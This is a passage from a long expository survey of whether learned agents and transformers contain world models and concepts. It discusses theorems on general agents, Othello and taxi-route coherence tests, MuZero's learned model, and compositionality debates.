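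The transition probabilities contain some causal information because they describe what happens when the agent acts, but Nayebi shows that they don't determine what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the robot has just failed to cross the sill at low speed, and each speed works half the time. In one house, the same loose board stops the robot at either speed, so going faster would not have helped. In another, success at one speed is independent of success at the other, so going faster would have had an even chance of working. The transition probabilities are the same in both houses, and we can't tell the houses apart even from a perfect agent's choices among the test goals.

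### When the agent can't see everything

Three papers extend the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that an experimenter can reset the environment, recreate the same history and query the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets can be imperfect, because accepting situations that are only close to the intended one adds a small, limited error, and the procedure then needs exponentially fewer samples.

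The result in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) does not require resets and also covers agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

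Cifuentes admits that the result is counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has tried the sill 25 times, and it may succeed without detecting that it has. It only has to calculate the first move. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in such an environment could be optimal without any information about the world. The result might also be false if the agent were penalised for slowness.

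An agent that makes one well-informed choice and then wanders blindly satisfies the theorem, but it does not resemble a robot that keeps track of a room. This is a reason to be careful with the word "model".

Nayebi gets closer to that kind of agent by asking what an agent's memory must contain. The agent bets on what it will observe after a series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same camera image of a closed door, but the door will open with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way, so it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 90%. An agent that bets well must therefore have a different memory after each history.

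Such bets show that the agent makes a distinction, but they don't reveal the probabilities it assigns. An agent should bet on the door opening whether it assigns that a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. An experimenter can find the number by letting the agent choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with known odds, and seeing at what odds its preference changes.

### A lookup table that passes

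Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. A table of moves, for example, could encode a world model without using it or knowing anything about the environment.

An environment like the one in the paper's experiment, with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states, has 2,000 transition probabilities. The proof requires competence only at the either-or goals, and for 25 attempts there are about 25 of these goals per transition. A table of 50,000 first moves would cover them all from one starting state. Another 400 entries, one for each pair of current state and destination, would specify how to get back for the next attempt. The procedure would recover good estimates of all 2,000 probabilities from an agent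 using this table, even though no entry contains a probability.

The table contains the information. For each transition, the 25 entries are "right" up to some value of k and "left" from there on, and the point where they switch shows the probability. But when the agent receives a goal, it looks up only one of those entries. It has no way to use the switching point for a goal that the table doesn't list.

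Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with n, so no physical memory could hold a table with an entry for each one. A network of ordinary size that handled a wide variety of goals would have to reuse something across them, and a compact model of the environment is a plausible candidate. This is a good argument for expecting world models in very general agents, but it depends on the size of the network, which is not part of the theorem.

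Richens and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true if it means that a general agent must acquire the information in a model. The theorem doesn't rule out training an agent without a separate predictor. It also doesn't rule out Brooks's design, since the information could be spread over many loops with no central description. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "world model", which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls surprisingly ambiguous. The paper notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

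### How this differs from probing

The procedure of Richens and colleagues, unlike a probe, estimates transition probabilities from the agent's choices, so it works even when the network's weights are secret. It needs no labelled examples, and the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. Richens and colleagues argue that it also avoids a problem with probing, where it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

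The procedure can also miss knowledge that a probe would find. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and its choices would then be poor evidence of what it encodes. Leela's network does this in a sense when it finds a winning move but plays another.

According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem supports searching for world models inside networks. An agent's policy is a function of its activations, so the activations of a sufficiently general agent, taken together over many goals, must encode a model. For any one goal, the activations need only enough information to choose between left and right, and the rest of the model could remain in the weights. A probe applied to a single run might therefore find no transition probabilities in an agent that satisfies the theorem.

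They also warn that interventions risk circular reasoning. If researchers change an agent's representation of the world and require it to adapt its behaviour sensibly, they may be assuming the causal model they want to find. This would be a problem for a proof that took such adaptation as a premise, but it is less of a problem for an experiment, because the agent can fail to adapt. The Sokoban agent usually failed to adapt when Taufeeque and colleagues redrew the arrows for its own path.

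### Content, format and concepts

The leading view among philosophers is that a model is a structural representation, one whose parts are related to each other as the things they stand for are. A floor plan is an example. Many philosophers would therefore say that the lookup table has no model, because it is a table. Butlin argues against the structural view and holds that models are distinguished by their content, not their format.

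The algorithm R-Max shows the appeal of defining a model by its content and how the agent uses it. Its tables look nothing like a map, but AI researchers count them as a model because the entries are about where each action leads. The table of first moves is not a model by this standard, because its entries pair a goal with a move and the agent uses none of them as information about where an action leads. Both are tables, so their format can't explain the difference. A model could therefore take a form nobody would recognise as a map, including the kernels that extend paths in the Sokoban network.

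Even an agent with a model in Butlin's sense might lack concepts of the things around it, because the theorem treats each state as having no parts. Suppose a room has 10 places for a sofa and 10 places for a lamp, which makes 100 states. An agent could store accurate transition probabilities for each state separately, and its representations of the states in which the sofa is by the window could have no part in common. The generality constraint requires a common part, which the agent could combine with a representation of any lamp position. The theorem guarantees that the agent's choices reflect what happens in all 100 states, but not that the agent represents a sofa.

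The theorem links competence to encoded information. If an agent achieves a wide range of long goals in a suitable environment, its policy must encode what its actions do, and we can establish this without a probe. How much it must encode depends on the goals. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, a robot whose goals don't depend on the colour of the sofa can be perfectly competent while treating a red sofa and a blue one as the same.

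## Coherence of a learned world model

A world model is coherent if its answers agree with each other, so that it treats different routes to the same state as leading to the same state. A model can predict almost perfectly without being coherent. Similarly, a taxi driver who had memorised a thousand routes without noticing that many of them pass through the same corners would do well until a closed road forced a switch from one route to another.

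The clearest tests of coherence use transformers that learn to predict the next move in a game or the next turn in a taxi ride. These networks do not learn from reward, but researchers know the exact rules of these small environments, so they can check every prediction.

### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

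Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares and was not given the board or the rules. In new games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised games.

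Small neural networks used as probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes did badly until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Accuracy then rose to 99.6%.

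Both teams also altered the encoded board. Li and colleagues changed one square, then counted how many of the network's top predictions were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves were missing from those predictions. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that can't arise in legal play. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by simply adding a vector.

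The network therefore encodes the board, and its predictions depend on that encoding in the expected way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the case a compelling example of an internal model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board features in seven language models and concludes that the evidence is now considerably stronger. But decoding the board from more networks doesn't show whether any of them treats a board the same way when two different openings lead to it.

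### Many local rules

A rival interpretation is that the network has learned many local rules and no general method for working out the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right but is wrong if D4 is empty, so something else in the network has to correct it.

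Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. Each tree tested at most four conditions in a row, such as whether a certain square is empty. The trees explained 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well, with an R² above 0.7. The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with that pattern, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore affect the output, but they are not the whole mechanism, and more than half the neurons in the layer don't fit a short rule well.

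The network also seems to use shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often represented the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler methods work at that stage because most remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Shortcuts might explain the rise, but neither study tested that.

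A network that uses local rules may still have a model of the board. A normal program would update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 consecutive steps. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about 60 layers to work this way, and this one has eight. It has to examine many lines of discs at once, and any method that does so will look like a set of separate rules. To find out whether the rules together describe a single board, researchers have to check whether the network's answers agree with each other.

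### A street with four junctions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests of whether a learned world model is coherent. Suppose a street has four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A car starts at A and can drive east or west from each junction, except off the ends of the street. A network learns from lists of turns and predicts which turns can come next.

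The routes "East" and "East, East, West" both end at B. A coherent network should allow the same continuations after both, and the *compression* test checks whether a given network does.

The *distinction* test checks whether the network separates different junctions. The next turn alone may not be enough to do this:

| Continuation | Starting at B | Starting at C |
|---|---|---|
| East | Possible | Possible |
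| West | Possible | Possible |
| East, East | Possible | Impossible |
| West, West | Impossible | Possible |

A network that ignored the car's position and always allowed both turns would be right at B and C. On a street with 1,000 junctions, it would be right at 998 of them. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, choosing a column at random is legal in more than 99% of positions. This method would score almost perfectly on a test that checks only whether the next move is legal, though it uses no information about the board.

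The compression score is calculated for pairs of routes that lead to the same state. The network generates 30 continuations after the first route. A turn counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. The pair scores 1 if the network also allows every turn in those continuations after the second route, and 0 otherwise. Distinction recall considers the continuations that really separate two states, such as "East, East" for B and C. It is the share of these that the network allows after a route to the first state but not after a route to the second.

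### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. For all three, the predicted next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

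The researchers also forced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn. The last three columns show the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
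| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means that roughly a third of routes contain at least one. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to make a route fail. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced. It had more training data than the others. Its size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained with traffic was just as large and did worst. Random walks also contain many turns that a sensible driver wouldn't take, so they prepare a network well for detours.

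Some of the low scores have less worrying explanations. A network that has learned to predict shortest routes should give little probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, which lowers its distinction recall. With simulated traffic, the turns a driver has already taken are evidence about which streets are slow, so even an ideal predictor might predict different continuations after two routes to the same corner. The compression test is also very strict. If the 30 continuations contained 1,500 turns, a network that made inconsistent predictions for one turn in 1,000 would pass only about 22% of the time.

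These explanations don't account for illegal turns after a detour, which are mistakes whatever the network was trained to predict. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just random.

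### Othello boards and seating plans

Li and colleagues had trained one Othello network on random games and another on human championship games, and the two scored very differently on both tests. The random-game network scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. The championship network scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves at random.

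Researchers found the local rules in networks like the one trained on random games, so a large collection of local rules can produce a coherent model of the board. An Othello network can therefore have both "a world model" and "a bag of rules", although the dispute treats them as alternatives. The championship network is a better example of an incoherent model. Its low compression score may partly reflect what an opening reveals about the players, but this can't explain its illegal moves.

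In the third setting, the researchers gave language models from 2023 and 2024 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. For example, "Ann is in seat 1, Ben is in seat 2" and "Cy is in seat 3, Ann is two seats from Cy" describe the same arrangement, so the same further statements are compatible with both. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the highest compression score, 0.53. These models are now old, and the researchers had to test them by asking questions instead of reading probabilities, but the results still show that a system can solve every puzzle and give contradictory answers about the intermediate steps.

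### Extrapolating from little data

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalizes when it learns something new. They fine-tuned the network, or trained it a little further, on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then examined its answers for new inputs. They call this method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations.

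Infinitely many rules fit any small set of examples. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does better than another on average over all possible rules. A method that extrapolates well in one kind of world must therefore favour the rules of that world, and this preference is its inductive bias. For example, suppose the street network is fine-tuned to answer 1 after the route "East". If its inductive bias favours rules in which the answer depends only on the junction where a route ends, it should also answer 1 after "East, East, West", which ends at the same junction.

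The best-known result concerns planets. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Its other answers were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. Newton's law says that

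F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The five formulas don't establish this, because a formula search always returns some formula, and it may return a different one each time if the network's answers are mostly error. The experiment does show that the network did not extrapolate using Newton's law.

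### Whether extrapolation reveals a world model

The study's own results give reasons to doubt that poor extrapolation means a missing world model. The table compares an Othello transformer trained to predict moves with one that started from random weights. For the first two columns, the researchers assigned each board a random 0 or 1 and fine-tuned both networks on 100 examples. "Same board" measures how consistently a network answered for the same board, and "different boards" measures how well its answers distinguished different boards. For the last column, the networks learned a separate task, reporting which colour has more discs.

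| Othello transformer | Same board | Different boards | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

Learning Othello had not helped by the first two measures. Yet it helped a great deal with a new task that depends on the board, so the trained network must have contained useful information about the board that these measures missed. The random answers may be part of the reason, because a network that represents a board square by square would give similar answers for similar boards, which the test penalises.

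The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. When it increased from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's "same board" score fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its "different boards" score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. In the probe's favour, a ratio of the two scores correlated with performance on new board tasks across the networks in the study, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

A smaller experiment with three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, separates having knowledge from applying it. Researchers gave the models a planet's positions and a few values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law, so they can't have failed because they didn't know it.

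*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives another, more specific explanation for the planet network's failure. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe on the symbols' vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and the law of gravity requires accurate distances. Later layers might contain a better map, since the network predicted positions so well.

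Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A network given a long stretch of the past orbit fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler did, while one given only the most recent positions learned to represent forces, as Newton did. So transformers can learn Newton's model, and a network that fits ellipses may still be coherent without representing force. The inductive bias probe tests for one world model, which researchers must choose in advance.

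Vafa and colleagues tested one alternative, that networks group together boards with the same legal next moves. The Othello transformer was worse at separating boards with the same legal next moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63). In the street example, this grouping would mean treating B and C alike. A transformer can do this and still work out later that the car has reached D, because it receives the whole route again at every turn.

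### MuZero's model and its habits

A network that only predicts the next move doesn't need a full model of its environment, and a planner may not need one either. MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts only rewards, values and moves. In theory, this is enough if the model correctly predicts the return of every policy the agent might consider.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The paper compared the total reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. The error was close to zero for one or two steps of the agent's usual behaviour, but it grew with longer sequences and was larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also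 bad at evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't discover a better policy if the model underestimates it.

In normal play, MuZero's search rarely exposes these errors. As in AlphaZero, each action gets a bonus based on the policy network's probability for it, called the policy prior. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and tried an action with a prior of 0.9 on 80 of those visits. With the constant c set to 1, that action's bonus is 0.9 × √100 / 81 = 0.11. An untried action with a prior of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.01 × √100 / 1 = 0.10. If both actions look equally good, the search will choose the first action again.

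He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout, and was much worse than planning with the true rules in the pole task. When they restored the original prior, planning did better than the policy network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. They confirmed in the pole task that the prior steered the search towards sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

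The experiment was harder for the model than normal play. The researchers replaced MuZero's value network with random simulated play to isolate the model's contribution, and random play leads to unfamiliar actions even when the prior guides the start of the search. They also did not test board games.

These failures of accuracy don't directly show incoherence. A test of coherence would check whether the model makes the same predictions after two sequences of actions, one familiar and one unusual, that lead to the same screen. The model may well fail this test, since its errors depend on how familiar the actions are, but He and colleagues did not run it.

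### Incomplete and incoherent models

A model can leave out much of its subject and still be coherent. An underground map, for example, omits streets and distorts distances, but each station appears once, and every route to a station ends at the same dot. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allows this kind of simplification. Having a concept also does not require complete knowledge of what it applies to.

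We can tell an incomplete model from an incoherent one by looking for a simpler set of states that is consistent with its answers. If a network treats B and C alike after every route, it has a coherent category, something like "a junction with a street on both sides", that is too coarse for planning two turns ahead. But if the network treats B differently depending on how the car got there, no simplification of the map will make its answers consistent.

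By this standard, a network that continues ellipses without representing force is merely incomplete. MuZero's model is incomplete too, but nobody has shown that it is incoherent. A model therefore doesn't fail a test of concepts just because it is limited to one purpose. The taxi network trained on shortest routes has a more serious problem. A probe can usually read the current intersection from its activations, so it has a feature concept of the intersection. But the generality constraint requires a representation that plays the same role each time the car arrives there, and the network has none.

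Even this failure is evidence only against the network having concepts of particular places. A visitor might recognise a square from its north side and from its south side without realising that it is the same square. The visitor still has the general concept SQUARE, despite lacking a single concept of that one. Similarly, a network could represent individual corners of Manhattan inconsistently and still represent what one-way streets have in common. Testing for that would require giving the network new combinations of familiar streets.

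## Recombination of parts

A compositional representation has reusable parts, and what those parts represent and how they are arranged determine what the whole represents. A taxi network with such representations could apply what it had learned about one-way streets to two streets that never appeared together in its training data. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes compositionality as the standard explanation of how people understand sentences they have never heard.

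People use "compositional" to describe different properties of a network. They may mean that it stores separate features along separate directions of its activations, that it reuses the same part in new combinations, or that its representations have constituents with roles. In the last sense, the network represents "the box is on the target" differently from "the target is on the box", even though the parts are the same.

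### Separate directions without roles

Suppose a robot can lift both a box and a target, which is a flat disc. Its network represents each scene with three numbers, which indicate whether a box is present, whether a target is present, and whether one thing is on top of another.

| Scene | Box | Target | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box is on the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The target is on the box | 1 | 1 | 1 |

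Linear probes would decode all three features perfectly. Setting the first number to 0 would remove the box without changing the target. The code's parts are also reusable. If a fourth number were added for a shelf, the same "box" number could be used for a box on a shelf. But the robot can't work out from this code which object to lift first.

A code with roles could have one block of numbers for the upper object and another for the lower one.

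| Scene | Upper: box | Upper: target | Lower: box | Lower: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is on the target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The target is on the box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern (1, 0) now stands for the box in either block. This helps the robot only if its network processes the two blocks in related ways. If the network learned unrelated weights for each block, it could not apply what it learned about boxes on top to boxes underneath.

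*Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) gives examples of animals representing features separately. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar by its angle and the distance by the number of waggles. Another bee could use the direction and ignore the distance, because each is a complete message. Similarly, when monkeys judged moving coloured dots, activity in their prefrontal cortex encoded colour and motion along independent directions, without attributing either to the other.

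A scene with a blue circle and a green triangle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a green circle and a blue triangle. To tell these scenes apart, a visual system has to bind each colour to the right shape. Accurate probes for colours and shapes therefore don't show that a network represents which object has which colour.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Russin and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Gareth Evans, who proposed the generality constraint. Evans imagined a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows what each name and predicate means and how to combine them. Another has learned 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. The two speakers agree about every sentence.

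Evans thought we could still tell the speakers apart. In principle, we could look for the parts in their internal states. We could also introduce a new name, z, in a single sentence, Fz, and find out whether they then understand Gz and Hz. The speaker with 100 separate facts would have no basis for understanding those sentences.

Most tests of compositionality in networks, like the test with the new name, use combinations that the network was not trained on. But behaviour on a limited set of new combinations can also mislead. The conventionally trained network in Kumar and colleagues' skull experiment produced the right picture, yet they call its representation *fractured* (split into redundant pieces) and *entangled* (mixed with unrelated information).

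Recombination should be unreliable in a network that has several copies of a concept or mixes one concept with another. If a network has several separate copies of "box", something it learns using one copy may not reach the others. If "box" is mixed with "near the wall", moving the box may change what the network represents about it. A network with several copies could still pass a test on new combinations if the copies happened to agree in the cases the researchers chose.

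### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are unsuitable as models of the mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It is also productive, because only limits such as memory and time restrict how many new thoughts a person can have.
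2. A symbol system explains both facts. Its representations have constituents, and its operations respond to their arrangement, so the same parts and operations can produce either thought about John and Mary.
3. The units of a neural network are connected only as causes and effects. Nothing in this design makes JOHN a constituent of both thoughts, so a network could learn one of them and not the other.
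4. If networks are not systematic, they are wrong as models of human thought.
5. If a network does turn out to be systematic, it has merely implemented a symbol system. Psychologists can then go on studying the symbols and leave the network to neuroscientists.

Russin and colleagues survey several replies. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the argument proves too much. Everyone in the debate accepts that a neural network can implement a symbol system. Such a network has the same basic features as any other, so if those features ruled out systematicity, they would rule it out in this network too.

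In 1997, Robert Hadley objected to the demand that a design guarantee systematicity. A symbol system doesn't guarantee it either, since a programmer could write one that handles "John loves Mary" and fails on "Mary loves John".

Paul Smolensky responded to the charge that a network with constituents merely implements a symbol system. He built networks that have constituents without copying such a system. These constituents need not have their own units. Shea compares them to two crossing searchlight beams. The light is the sum of both beams where they cross, but each beam continues towards its own target.

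Chalmers's reply seems decisive if step 3 is a claim about what networks can do. It leaves open the weaker claim that ordinary training rarely produces systematic networks, which only experiments can settle. The objection that a network merely implements a symbol system matters to psychologists who want a new theory of thought. It matters much less to whether a policy has concepts, because a policy that implemented a symbol system would be a good candidate for having concepts in Fodor's sense.

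### A network that practises on new grammars

Russin and colleagues conclude that recent networks have plausibly overcome the first half of the dilemma, the claim that networks can't behave systematically. They emphasise two remedies: designing networks that favour compositional solutions, and metalearning, in which a network is trained on many small tasks until it becomes good at learning new ones. They suggest that language models gain something similar from learning to predict text.

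In a prominent example of metalearning, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small grammar for translating invented words into sequences of colours. In one episode, "fep" means "twice" and "gazzer" means "three times". The network receives some translated examples and has to translate new phrases. Lake and Baroni claimed that it matched or exceeded people in systematic generalization.

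Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They compared the grammars of 200 validation episodes with those used in training, ignoring which word stood for which colour or operation. In 179 of the 200, the combination of operations had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised these patterns and used the examples only to match each word to its operation.

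Woydt and colleagues also ran the trained network ten times on every query in the test episodes. In the three worst episodes, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of queries correctly. In the worst, it often took "fep" to mean "three times". The only example with "fep" also contained "gazzer", but other examples made the meaning of "gazzer" clear, so a systematic learner could have worked out the difference between the two words. In another episode, the network interpreted phrases with the same structure in different ways.

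They propose that a successful system should consistently avoid unsystematic errors. A network that always took "fep" to mean "three times" would make a systematic error, whereas this network's answers to the same query varied between runs. The distinction is useful for diagnosing errors, but the requirement looks too strict as a condition for compositional thought, since few people who add up long bills by hand would meet it.

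The paper's conclusion is also much broader than its new evidence. Woydt and colleagues selected the worst episodes from one network that handles phrases of at most ten words. Their results undermine the claim that this network is reliably systematic, but can't show that no neural network is. Russin and colleagues point out that large language models write computer programs, a task that researchers had also thought would require compositional processing.

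### Operations that work on any content

Parts are useful only if the system can process new arrangements of them. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Shea therefore classifies computations by what makes them reliable. A *content-specific* step is reliable only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. When an image network goes from certain pixels to the label "train", the step works because those pixels usually come from pictures of trains, so it would be useless for recognizing cherries.

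A *non-content-specific* step works regardless of what its inputs represent. A person can use "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to infer that Abe flies. The same inference works for trains, cherries or an invented animal.

Some reinforcement learning agents store every situation they meet and the reward that followed. To judge an action in a new situation, the agent compares that situation with each stored one and averages the rewards from the closest matches. It uses the same calculation for every situation, so it can benefit from an experience that has occurred only once. The calculation takes longer as the store grows, whereas an ordinary trained network responds quickly but learns slowly.

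Someone could object that every neural network applies the same operations, since each unit just adds up weighted inputs. Shea replies that the distinction applies to whole patterns of activation, which make up the network's representations. At that level, an ordinary image network processes patterns for trains differently from patterns for cherries, even though its units all do the same kind of arithmetic.

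The Sokoban network's kernels fall between Shea's two examples. The kernel that extends a path to the right does the same thing on every square, wherever the box is. But it is reliable only because its channel represents pushes to the right. If the channel represented pushes to the left, shifting its activation to the right would draw the wrong path. The kernel is therefore content-specific by Shea's definition.

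According to Shea, human concepts take part in both kinds of computation. Seeing a cat can activate the concept CAT, and a person can also use CAT in an inference that would work just as well for dogs. On this view, a policy could recognise boxes in every position and still lack part of what makes human concepts powerful if it had no general operation to apply to BOX.

### Fodor's conditions as unit tests

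Lovering and Pavlick turned several of Fodor's conditions for concepts into unit tests, which are small checks that programmers run on separate parts of a program. They used artificial images that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations had an invented name. A "dax", for example, consisted of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout.

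The study tested five image networks, three of them already trained on large collections of other images. Linear classifiers predicted both the invented names and the separate features from the networks' outputs.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changing only the relevant feature changes the name correctly | About 98% correct |
| Types | A probe for a feature also works in combinations it was not trained on | About 75% after training in one context, higher after training in many |
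| Modularity | Removing one feature leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| Causality | Removing a feature stops the system from using it to choose a name | All five networks failed |

In a harder version of the grounding test, each name went with a particular colour in 99% of the training images. When the colours no longer matched the names, the three networks with earlier training still chose the right name about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

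In the test of types, a probe might learn to distinguish layouts using only ovals with clean outlines and then be tested on rectangles. A score of 75% is well above chance, which is one third for layout and shape and one half for outline. It suggests that the network represents "vertical" similarly whichever shape it occurs with. However, the combinations were new only to the probe. The classifier that chose names was trained on all 18, so the test doesn't show whether the system could name a combination missing from its training.

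In the causality test, Lovering and Pavlick removed from the network's output the direction that best separated the layouts. A probe could then no longer identify the layout, but the classifier that chose names still distinguished layouts far better than chance. When they removed more directions, performance fell for all the features, including the ones they wanted to keep.

The networks may represent "oval" and "horizontal" but also have a separate representation of the whole combination, which the classifier uses directly. Or the method may have removed only some of the information about layout. In that case the success on modularity is also less impressive, because the test removed what one probe relied on and not the feature itself. Redundant copies of a feature, as in Kumar and colleagues' fractured network, would produce this pattern, although Lovering and Pavlick did not test for them.

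They also looked at earlier layers, where the parts might cause the representation of the whole. As this idea predicts, probes could recognise the separate features at earlier layers than the combinations. The idea also predicts that if a probe misclassifies an oval as a rectangle, a classifier that depends on that feature should choose the corresponding wrong name. But in most of the networks, the two kinds of error agreed closely only at the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, since both classifiers might have been guessing in the earlier layers.

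None of these tests involved roles. An image counted as a "dax" if it had three features at once, and their order made no difference. A code like the robot's first one, with a single number for each feature, could pass all four tests.

### Hidden properties of 27 objects

*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose parts are much easier to inspect. The agent encounters 27 objects, which it knows only by number. Each object has a mass, a charge and a size, each with three possible values. The agent never observes these properties. It can only predict the outcomes of six experiments, such as putting an object on a scale or hitting it, and receives a reward when it is right. Each property determines the outcomes of two experiments.

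The agent is not a neural network in the usual sense. It has a layer of 27 objects, a layer of nine blank labels and a layer of 18 predictions. To make a prediction, it jumps at random from the object to a label and from the label to a prediction. The probability of jumping from i to j is

P(j | i) = h_ij / Σ_k h_ik

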